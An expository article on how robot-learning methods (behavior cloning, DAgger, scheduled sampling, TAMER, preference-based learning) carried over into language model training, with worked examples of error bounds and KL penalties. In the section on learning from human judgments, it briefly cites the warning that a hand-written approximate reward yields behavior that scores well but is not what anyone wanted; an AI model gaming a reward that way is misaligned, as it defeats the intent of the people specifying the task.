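# From Robot Learning to Language Model Training: Demonstrations, Human Feedback and Meta-Learning

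## Background: robot control and text generation as the same kind of problem

Robot learning is the branch of machine learning in which engineers train a robot's controller on data instead of programming each movement by hand. The data can come from a person who demonstrates the task or from one who judges the robot's attempts. Robotics researchers also worked on meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks so that learning a new one takes little practice. Companies now use versions of these methods to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after first training them on ordinary text.

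Researchers in both robot control and text generation describe their work using the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of successive choices in which each choice affects the situation in which the next is made. Once text generation is described this way, researchers can in principle apply an algorithm built for a robot arm to a language model without changing its equations. How well the algorithm works depends on a few practical differences between the two problems that the equations don't specify.

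### A cup and a question

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup. At each step its controller receives information called the state, such as a camera image and the height of the gripper. The controller responds with an action, such as a small movement to the left or a command to close the gripper. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes this rule. An episode is one attempt to pick up the cup, from the starting position to success or failure, and the horizon is the number of steps in it. The reward is a number that scores what happened. Reinforcement learning (RL) searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average.

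Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, defined these terms for seven real robot arms grasping assorted objects. The state was an image from a camera over the robot's shoulder, plus the gripper's height and whether it was open. An action combined a movement in three dimensions, a rotation, commands to open or close the gripper, and a command to stop. The episode ended with the stop command or after 20 steps. The reward was 1 if the gripper then held an object above a certain height and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.05 for each earlier step to encourage faster grasps. A camera image may not show the full state, since one object can hide behind another. Kalashnikov and colleagues assumed that the current view held everything the policy needed, but acknowledged that a model with partial observation would be more general.

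An arm can also learn without any reward. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) used 53 demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task done properly, to train an arm to rearrange cups. Two cameras supplied the images, and each action consisted of six joint positions and a gripper command. The simplest version of the policy scored 80 out of 160 points over 20 trials.

A language model might be asked, "What is the capital of Australia?" Its input and output consist of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The first state is the question. The first action might be the fragment "Can", which makes the new state the question followed by "Can". The second action might be "berra", and the third a special token that ends the answer. The episode has a horizon of three, and a grader might give it a reward of 1.

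Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write this out in general form. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_0, y_1, \dots$ the tokens of the answer. Then

$$s_t = (x, y_0, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_0, \dots, y_t).$$

The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token on the end. The reward is zero until the end token arrives, when the whole answer receives its score $R(x, y)$. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

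$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If the three tokens above have probabilities 0.8, 0.99 and 0.9, the model gives that exact answer about 71% of the time.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a language model is already a policy, because it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every step. RL can therefore adjust the model's own weights, without a separate policy, to make high-scoring sequences more likely.

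One can also treat the entire answer as a single action, so that the episode ends after one step. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit problem. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q\** that standard practice mixes the two descriptions, because it assigns the reward to the whole answer but optimizes token by token. A 500-token answer has a horizon of 500 if each token is a step and 1 if the whole answer is a single step, so any claim about how mistakes grow with the horizon has to specify what counts as a step.

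### Where the two problems differ

| | Robot arm | Language model answering a question |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Usually continuous, such as joint positions | Discrete: one token from a fixed vocabulary |
| Dynamics | Unknown: friction, slipping, hidden objects | Known: the token joins the end of the text |
| Resets | Costly: someone has to put the cup back | Cheap: feed in the same text again, from any point |
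| Starting policy | None in much older work, often a pretrained model now | A pretrained model |
| Human judgment | Seconds for a short clip, minutes for a long task | Seconds for a short answer, far longer for a proof or a program |

Discrete actions are convenient because a language model can list the probability of every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, a large number of actions by the standards of RL. No controller can list every possible arm movement. To find a good one, Kalashnikov and colleagues sampled 64 candidate actions, fitted a bell curve to the best six, and sampled again from the curve. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer robot model, from the company Physical Intelligence, that generates continuous movements by gradually refining random noise. That technique does not readily yield the probability of a given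 movement. Policy gradient methods, a large family of RL algorithms, raise the log-probability of actions that turned out well, so they are straightforward to use on text but awkward to use on such a robot.

The two columns can overlap, however. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) describes robot policies that share the same design until the final stage. At that stage, some produce continuous commands, while others produce movements as discrete tokens, much as a language model produces words.

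Text generation is easy to reset because its dynamics are known. Each action only adds a token to the text, so an engineer can return to any point in an answer by feeding the model the text up to that point. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used this in *VinePPO* to work out which steps of a mathematical solution mattered. They stopped at an intermediate step, had the model finish the solution several times, and averaged the scores to estimate how promising that step was. On two sets of mathematics problems, their method beat PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy gradient algorithm) in as little as a third of the time. To do the same with a robot arm moving a cup, someone would have to restore the arm, the cup and the table to the same halfway position over and over. In 2026, Amin and colleagues still relied on people to reset their robots between episodes.

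The row on starting policies has changed most, as robotics has moved toward language modeling. *QT-Opt* began with no prior knowledge of objects or physics and learned from more than 580,000 grasp attempts over several weeks. The model that Amin and colleagues trained started from a network that already handled images and language, then learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots before it practiced any one task.

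Human judgment was quick in the early experiments because the clips were short. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and the average comparison took three to five seconds. The experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. A modern robot task such as making an espresso takes 5 to 15 minutes, and someone has to check the result. Text can be hard to judge even when it is short, because a reader may finish an answer in seconds and not notice that it is wrong.

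All of this assumes a model that answers and stops. A model that uses tools has to interact with an external environment, as a robot does. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the model outputs a search or a click and the site returns the next page. The state is still text, but the model no longer produces all of it and cannot know in advance what the next page will contain. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as acting over many steps in a partly observed world with uncertain transitions, much as a roboticist would describe a robot arm. Resetting the environment is also harder, because feeding the old conversation back into a model does not cancel an order on a real shopping site.

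### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the source of the data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. The loss for each token is $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, the negative log of the probability the model gave that token.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same loss on a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with good answers. The equivalent in robotics is behavior cloning, which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines as supervised learning that predicts the expert's action from recorded expert behavior. SFT is behavior cloning applied to a pretrained language model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues call pretraining behavior cloning as well. This is mathematically correct, but the people who wrote the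 web were not demonstrating how to be a helpful assistant. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, since a model can capture the statistics of language and still not do what its user wants. SFT is one remedy, and another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to people's judgments and then trains the policy to score well on it.

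On-policy data is generated by the policy under training, and off-policy data by anything else, including a human expert or an older version of the same policy. Expert demonstrations are off-policy, so a policy cloned from them trains only on states that the expert reached. If it then knocks the cup sideways, it may be in a state that no demonstration covers. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting accumulation of errors as a major drawback of behavior cloning. It presents as a correction DAgger, an algorithm in which the expert provides the right action for states the learner itself reached.

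On-policy data is hard to collect for robots because every change to the policy requires a new round of physical attempts. Kalashnikov and colleagues judged this impractical and built their method around off-policy data, adding a moderate amount of on-policy practice at the end. Language models can generate fresh answers far more easily, but their RL is typically still not strictly on-policy. Han and Hu give two reasons. Large systems often generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model, and the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even with identical weights.

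Even small gaps like these matter because they multiply across tokens. The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the policy in training to its probability under the policy that produced it. If that ratio is 1.01 at every token, then over 1,000 tokens it reaches about 21,000, and a single answer can outweigh the rest of the batch. Correcting each token separately avoids such extreme weights but optimizes only an approximation to the original goal.

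### Measuring how far a policy has moved

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no". The original model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the new model from the old is

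$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368.$$

The divergence depends on which model comes first. With the old model first, it is about 0.511. If the new model always answers "yes", the divergence is 0.693 with the new model first but infinite with the old model first, because the new model never gives an answer that the old one gave half the time.

Language model training uses both orders. Chaudhari and colleagues show that pretraining minimizes the divergence with the data first, which severely penalizes a model for treating real text as impossible. RL commonly puts the new policy first, in a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. Kazemnejad and colleagues write the objective as expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose "yes" earns a reward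 of 1, "no" earns 0, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Raising the probability of "yes" to 0.9 adds 0.4 to the expected reward and 0.368 to the penalty, so the objective rises slightly. Raising it to 1 instead adds 0.5 to the expected reward and 0.693 to the penalty, so the objective falls below its starting value. The objective is highest when the probability of "yes" is about 0.73.

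### Three senses of transfer

Robot control and text generation share their mathematics, so it is easy to find a robotics method that almost any part of language model training seems to come from, and in some cases it did. Saying that a method was transferred can mean any of three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

Documented descent means that the later researchers took the method from the earlier work, as shown by citations, shared authors and reused algorithms. A citation attached to the borrowed component is much stronger evidence than one in a list of background reading. *VinePPO* is a clear, small-scale example, taking its name and central idea from the "vine" variant of TRPO, a 2015 RL algorithm. Kazemnejad and colleagues cite that variant, note its authors' warning that it works only where one can reset to intermediate states, and observe that text meets this condition.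 RLHF's descent is also documented, since Rafailov and colleagues trace its original focus to control problems. But a method can have more than one documented source. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, finds RLHF's origins in economics and philosophy as well as optimal control.

Independent reinvention, where two groups arrive at the same procedure separately, is the hardest of the three to establish. The procedures have to match step by step, and there should be no sign that the later group knew of the earlier work. Missing citations are weak evidence of this, especially when researchers move between robotics and language labs. A statement from the later group that it learned of the earlier work only afterwards is much stronger evidence.

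A similarity noticed afterwards is a mathematical claim and doesn't imply that one field influenced the other. Pretraining is an obvious example. Speech-recognition researchers were fitting models that predict the next word in the 1970s without drawing on robotics, and the description of this as behavior cloning came later. Supporting such a claim requires an explicit mapping between the two problems and a check that the assumptions behind any borrowed theorem hold in the new setting. Foster and colleagues take this approach, treating imitation learning as a conceptual framework for studying text generation. The similarity can still be useful, because a theorem about robots also applies to text if its assumptions hold there.

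## 1988 to 2015: copying demonstrations and the growth of small errors

### A van that learned to steer

A cloned policy can end up in states that its expert never reached. Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, dealt with this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s while training a neural network to drive a van. The network, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), received a low-resolution camera image and readings from a laser range finder and chose among 45 steering directions.

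The 1988 version learned from artificial images rather than from a human driver. Pomerleau judged in *ALVINN* that collecting images of enough real roads would be too difficult, so he wrote a program that drew 1,200 road images. The correct answer for each was the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road seven meters ahead. After training on these images, the network drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus. Pomerleau hoped to train next on images recorded while a person drove, but he foresaw that a network trained only on accurate driving would not learn how to return to the center of the road after a mistake.

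By 1991 Pomerleau had a solution, which he described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 meters. Each shifted image showed roughly how the road would look if the van had drifted off center, and the software adjusted the driver's recorded steering to match. One image thus became 15 training examples. Pomerleau also worried that a long straight stretch would make the network lose its ability to handle curves, so he kept a buffer of 200 road scenes and replaced only 15 at a time. After training on about five minutes of a person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not encountered in training.

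Shifting the images worked because simple geometry gives the right steering for a van that is half a meter too far left. Few tasks have such a formula, so demonstrations usually leave some situations uncovered.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage these gaps can do. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. A cloned policy $\pi$ picks a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert reaches. Then

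$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The proof, which Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, sets out in lecture slides, separates the time before the learner's first mistake from the time after it. In outline:

1. Until the learner first departs from the expert, it reaches the same states with the same probabilities as the expert would. The chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, its error rate on the expert's states at that step.
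2. After the mistake, the learner may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and a low error rate on the expert's states guarantees nothing there. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most $T$.
3. A first mistake at step $t$ therefore adds at most $T\epsilon_t$ to the expected cost. The $\epsilon_t$ average $\epsilon$, so they sum to $T\epsilon$, and the total is at most $T \times T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$.

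With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the policy would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per episode if it always stayed in states the expert visits. The bound on the extra cost is $0.001 \times 100^2 = 10$. Doubling $T$ to 200 doubles the average number of mistakes to 0.2 but quadruples the bound to 40.

Errors do less damage in most tasks, but some tasks do reach this worst case. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) gives an example with three states, in which a policy collects a reward of 1 per step as long as it starts correctly. Suppose the cloned policy makes the wrong choice at the first step with probability 0.1 and makes no other mistake on the expert's path. Its average error rate over 100 steps is still 0.001. The wrong choice leads to a state that the expert never visits, where the policy earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The expert collects 99. The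 cloned policy collects 99 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, so on average it collects 9.9 less than the expert.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) credits an even earlier example, from sequence prediction, to a 2006 workshop paper by Matti Kääriäinen. A program labels 100 items in a row, all of which should have the same label. It copies the previous label but switches by mistake one time in a thousand. If someone supplies the correct previous label each time, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average. If it has to use its own previous label, one switch makes every later label wrong until it happens to switch back, and the expected number of wrong labels rises to about 4.7. A language model also conditions each prediction on its own earlier ones. Foster and colleagues later reexamined whether errors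 in behavior cloning have to grow this fast.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The quadratic term comes from measuring errors in one set of states and paying for them in another. Suppose instead that $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches. Ross and Bagnell's analysis then leads to a different bound, which Ross and colleagues state as

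$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound follows from considering an episode in which the learner acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later replaces one expert action with one learner action. The two differ with average probability $\epsilon$, and when they do, the cost rises by at most $u$. Going from an episode run entirely by the expert to one run entirely by the learner takes $T$ such moves, so the cost rises by at most $uT\epsilon$.

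With the same numbers as before, this bound is $0.1u$. If the expert can undo any mistake and $u$ is 2, the bound is 0.2 instead of 10. If a mistake is permanent, like dropping a glass, $u$ can be as large as 100 and the bound returns to 10. The two values of $\epsilon$ are also measured on different states, the expert's and the policy's own. An error rate of 0.001 may be harder to reach on the policy's own states, which are more varied.

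One way to train policies on the states they will actually meet is to learn a separate one for each step. In Ross and Bagnell's forward training algorithm, the policy for step 1 learns from ordinary demonstrations. The engineer then runs it for one step, hands control to the expert, and uses the expert's next action to train the policy for step 2, and so on. But a 100-step task needs 100 policies, trained in order, and the method produces nothing usable until the last one is finished.

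DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, needs only one policy. Ross and colleagues' algorithm runs as follows:

```
D = empty dataset
policy[1] = any policy
for i = 1 to N:
    for several episodes of T steps:
        at each step, let the expert act with probability beta[i];
            otherwise let policy[i] act
        record each state s
    for each recorded state s:
        ask the expert for the right action a in s
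        add (s, a) to D
    policy[i+1] = policy trained by supervised learning on all of D
return the policy that performs best in validation
```

Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round is plain behavior cloning. In the simplest version, $\beta$ is 0 in every later round, which gives the learner full control. The expert still names an action at every step, but in the driving example from Bagnell's *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015), the computer records the teacher's steering without carrying it out. If the learner drifts towards the edge of the road, the next dataset includes the teacher's steering for that position. Keeping all the old data prevents the policy from forgetting earlier situations, much as Pomerleau's buffer did.

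### What the guarantee needs

Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with the horizon. The term $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the single policy that would, in hindsight, have fitted the states from all $N$ rounds best.

The proof treats each round as a test. The expert's answers determine policy $i$'s score on the states it has just reached, which it did not train on. A learning algorithm has "no regret" if its average loss over many such tests approaches that of the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. With such an algorithm, if one policy could have handled all the rounds with an average error of $\epsilon_N$, then the errors of the successive policies on their own states also average close to $\epsilon_N$. At least one of these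 policies must do as well as the average.

This argument depends on several conditions:

- An expert has to be available throughout training and able to name the right action in states that it would never have entered.
- Mistakes have to be recoverable, because otherwise $u$ grows with $T$.
- Some policy of the chosen type has to fit the expert's answers across all the states collected. If none can, $\epsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak.
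- The supervised learner has to have the no-regret property. Bagnell noted that formal results covered only methods such as linear predictors and kernel machines, though DAgger often worked well outside them.

The number of rounds in the theorem grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, assuming unlimited episodes in each round. The experiments used far fewer rounds.

DAgger also treats every disagreement with the expert equally, whether it leads to a scratch or a crash. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning (2014)* addressed this by using the expert's cost-to-go, the total cost that would follow if the expert took over after a given action. Estimates of this cost reflect the actual goal better, but Bagnell warned that they can require much more computation and data.

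### Karts, Mario and a forest

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human expert supplied the steering, and a linear controller learned to predict it from a small color image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all similar and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. According to Bagnell, it failed three to four times per lap. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that chooses at random among several learned policies, it still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

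In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, so it could choose an action for any number of game states. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy cloned from it had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policy reached such positions during training and learned to get out of them. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, it traveled an average of 2,980 units when the planner controlled only the first round, and 3,030 when the planner's share of control halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggested that the planner's occasional help freed Mario from obstacles, which produced more varied data.

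Both of these were games, but Bagnell also describes a flying robot that learned by the same method to dodge trees in a dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. In many of its remaining failures, the robot avoided one tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. More correction could not fix this, because the policy had no memory and so the state did not include the tree the robot had just passed.

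### Sequence labeling came first

The third experiment in the DAgger paper tested handwriting recognition rather than a control task. A program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter to help with the next. The dataset contained roughly 6,600 words and 52,000 characters. A program that read each letter separately was 82% accurate. Using the previous letter raised accuracy to 83.6% when training always supplied the correct one, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain was modest, partly because a wrong guess affected only a small part of the next input.

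Ross and colleagues took this view of the problem from SEARN, a method that Hal Daumé III, John Langford and Daniel Marcu published in 2009. SEARN was designed for structured prediction, in which a program predicts many related outputs, such as a part of speech for every word in a sentence. Attia and Dayan (2018) describe its steps in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*. It starts with a policy that always gives the correct answer, taken from the labeled data. It runs the current policy on each example, estimates the cost of every possible choice at every position, trains a new classifier on those costs, and mixes that classifier with the old policy. It repeats this cycle until the policy hardly depends on the correct answers, then removes them.

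DAgger kept SEARN's central idea of training on the states that the learner's own predictions produce, and it can also withdraw the expert gradually, as SEARN does. But SEARN trains each new classifier only on the latest round of data and returns a random mixture of classifiers, while DAgger trains on data from all rounds and returns one policy. On Mario, DAgger beat SEARN at every setting Ross and colleagues tried, but on handwriting SEARN's best settings did about as well as DAgger.

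This influence is documented, but it runs from sequence labeling to robot control. Ross and colleagues cite SEARN for the specific idea they reuse, and they describe structured prediction as a "degenerate" form of imitation learning in which the dynamics only pass earlier predictions along. The same description fits a language model adding tokens to a text. The abstract of Ross's doctoral thesis, in the CMU Robotics Institute's *PhD Thesis Defense* notice, also lists both speech-to-text and robot control as sequential prediction problems.

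In labeling tasks, unlike most robot tasks, the labeled data contains the expert's answer for every state the learner can reach. If a program misreads the first letter of "cat" as "o", the correct second letter is still "a", so the expert doesn't have to provide another label.

### Scheduled sampling and exposure bias

Neural networks trained to generate text had the same mismatch. During training, the network received the correct previous token at each step, a practice called teacher forcing, but during generation it received the previous token it had produced itself. Sokolov equates teacher forcing with behavior cloning and calls the resulting problem "exposure bias", a common term in work on text, because the model was never exposed to its own mistakes during training.

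Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a simple remedy. For each prediction in training, the network receives the correct previous token with probability $q$, and otherwise one that it generated itself. The probability starts near 1, because an untrained network produces nonsense, and decreases over time. The target is always the next token of the original sentence.

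They tested the method on image captioning, using 75,000 images for training and 5,000 for evaluation. BLEU-4 and CIDEr both measure overlap with captions written by people, and higher scores are better.

| Previous token in training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Scheduled, but with random tokens in place of the model's own | 29.2 | 90.9 |
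| Always the model's own | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Bengio and colleagues also used scheduled sampling in the system that won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. Training with random tokens in place of the model's own predictions produced over half of the CIDEr gain but less than a quarter of the BLEU-4 gain, so part of the benefit may have come from training on noisy input. On a parsing task, scheduled sampling raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 86.54 to 88.08. Bengio and colleagues said it was unclear whether the method had fixed the mismatch between training and inference or merely reduced overfitting.

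The link to the earlier work is partly documented. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that control researchers had already noticed the mismatch, and noted that scheduled sampling trains a single model continuously, whereas SEARN trains a new one each round. *Professor Forcing (2016)* calls scheduled sampling closely related to both SEARN and DAgger. However, scheduled sampling lacks an expert who responds to the learner's actual state, which DAgger's guarantee depends on.

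Suppose the correct caption is "A man rides a horse" and the network generates "horse" as its second word. The text so far is "A horse", but the target for the next word is still "rides", which pushes the network towards "A horse rides a horse". An expert shown this beginning might continue with "carries a man". In open-ended text, a mistake often makes the original labels wrong, which doesn't happen in handwriting.

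Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this flaw is built into the objective. For sequences of two tokens, let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the model's, with subscripts for the first and second token. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \| Q_1) + q\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_{2|z} \| Q_{2|z}) + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_2 \| Q_{2|z}).$$

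The first two terms reward the model for learning the right first token and the right second token given the first. In the last term, $z$ is a token the model generated, and it is unrelated to the second token of the original sentence. The model therefore learns to predict how common each second token is overall, regardless of the first token.

Suppose a dataset contains only "Sri Lanka" and "Costa Rica", equally often. With enough data, ordinary training teaches the model that "Lanka" always follows "Sri". If $q$ is 0.5, the model is given the real first word half the time, and the second word matches it. The other half of the time, it is given a first word it generated itself, which has a 50% chance of matching the second word. The best prediction after "Sri" is then "Lanka" with probability 0.75 and "Rica" with probability 0.25. As $q$ falls to 0, the two become equally likely. Statisticians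 call such a method inconsistent, because it would not learn the true distribution even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

Huszár speculated that the inconsistent method had won a competition because training stopped before the model reached the flawed optimum. He also disputed the diagnosis, attributing the bad samples to maximum likelihood itself, which pushes a model with limited capacity to cover everything in the data, even if it then produces things that never occur there. He argued that the KL divergence with the model as its first argument would suit text generation better but was impractical to optimize directly.

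Later work also found practical limits. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation (2021)* cites a 2017 finding that the method's gradient carries too little information to distinguish a local error from one that leads to further errors. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling (2019)* notes that the original algorithm must generate replacement tokens one at a time, which slows training. A closer counterpart of DAgger for open-ended text would need a teacher that can suggest a good next token after any beginning, even a very unusual one. Researchers later used stronger language models as teachers.

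## 2008 to 2017: learning a reward from human judgments of robot behavior

### Behavior that is easier to judge than to perform

DAgger depends on an expert who can name the right action, but for some robots no such expert exists. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* that a person demonstrating a task on a jointed arm has to choose a path for the gripper and a consistent position for the whole arm at every moment. Swarms of small robots are harder still. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) write in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* that a designer may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what any single robot should do.

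People can often recognize good behavior that they could not produce themselves. Zhang and colleagues compare them to a sports coach, whose comments help a professional athlete even though the coach can't perform at the same level. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) doesn't help in these cases because it infers a reward from demonstrations, which these people can't provide. An engineer could write the reward by hand, but the formula would have to calculate from sensor readings how well the robot had done the task. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind give the example of scrambling an egg in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They warn that a simple approximate formula often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

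### Signals of approval

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, asked very little of the trainer, who watched a program play Tetris and signaled approval or disapproval. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The program described the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. Let $\Delta f$ be the change in these numbers when a piece lands. The program predicted the trainer's signal as a weighted sum, $w \cdot \Delta f$, and after receiving the actual signal $r$ it corrected the weights:

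$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(r - w \cdot \Delta f)\,\Delta f,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For each new piece, it worked out the result of every legal placement and chose the one with the highest predicted signal. It did not add up expected future signals, as RL would, because Knox and Stone assumed that trainers already consider the later consequences of a move when they judge it.

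Nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained the program. By the third game, it cleared an average of about 66 lines. The fastest earlier learner in Knox and Stone's comparison had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. But the best learner without a trainer cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games, far more than TAMER ever did. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could teach the program nothing more. Knox and Stone suspected that their simple learning rule limited its performance.

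An agent can become better at a task than the person who trains it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 experiment with Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses a neural network, in which the trained agent outperformed its trainers.

It is unclear what a signal of approval measures, because trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. A move praised in the first game may earn no praise in the fourth. TAMER treats the signal as a reward for the action itself, and Knox and Stone dealt with changing standards by giving recent signals more influence. COACH, a 2017 algorithm, instead treats the signal as a judgment of how much better the action was than the learner's current policy. In COACH's tests with simulated feedback, whether such algorithms converged depended critically on whether the feedback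 had the meaning they assumed.

### Ranking runs and comparing clips

A person can say which of two behaviors is better without using a consistent rating scale. In Akrour and colleagues' 2011 method, a robot performs a behavior and an expert ranks it against the earlier ones. The robot then learns a score that agrees with the rankings, tries out new policies by itself, and shows the expert only the most promising one. When choosing which policy to show, it adds a bonus for behavior unlike anything the expert has seen.

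Akrour and colleagues based the score on the robot's behavior rather than directly on its neural network's weights, because a tiny change in the weights can turn the robot left instead of right at an obstacle and alter everything that follows. They grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, described each run by the fraction of time it spent in each cluster, and computed the score as a weighted sum of these fractions. In a simulated maze, the robot reached its goal after showing the expert an average of 39 policies, compared with 140 when the expert had to judge every candidate. The "expert" was a fixed rule that preferred whichever run got closer to the goal or reached it sooner, so the experiment did not test how well the method would cope with a real person's inconsistencies.

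The following year, in *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) reduced the expert's job to judging whether each run was better than the best so far. They tested the method on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and on a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy sets the drug dose. A fixed rule again supplied the expert's answers. After about 15 answers on each task, the method matched IRL, which had started with an expert demonstration.

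Watching whole runs takes time. Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* proposed showing the expert two short runs from the same starting state, in some tasks only ten steps long, and asking which was closer to the desired behavior. Wilson and colleagues used the answers to estimate the expert's ideal policy without a reward function. They too simulated the expert, and their method needed a simulator that could start from any state.

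### Corrections from real users

Jain and colleagues tested their method on people. They wanted a Baxter robot to move groceries across a checkout counter in ways that suited its user, such as keeping a knife away from bystanders. The user could look down a ranked list of paths and click on the first one that was better than the robot's top choice, or take hold of the arm and move one point on the path. Either way, the new path only had to be slightly better.

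The robot scored a path $y$ as $w \cdot \phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ lists features such as how far an object tilts. If the user replaced $y$ with $\bar y$, the robot updated its weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\bar y) - \phi(y).$$

If the user's path tilts an egg carton less than the robot's did, the weight on tilting goes down, and the robot will favor level paths next time. Jain and colleagues proved that the average gap between the robot's paths and the user's ideal ones shrinks at least as fast as $1/(\alpha\sqrt{T})$ over $T$ rounds, apart from an extra term. Here $\alpha$ is the share of the possible improvement that a typical correction achieves, and the extra term accounts for corrections that achieve less. If users' corrections achieve half as much, the robot may need four times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

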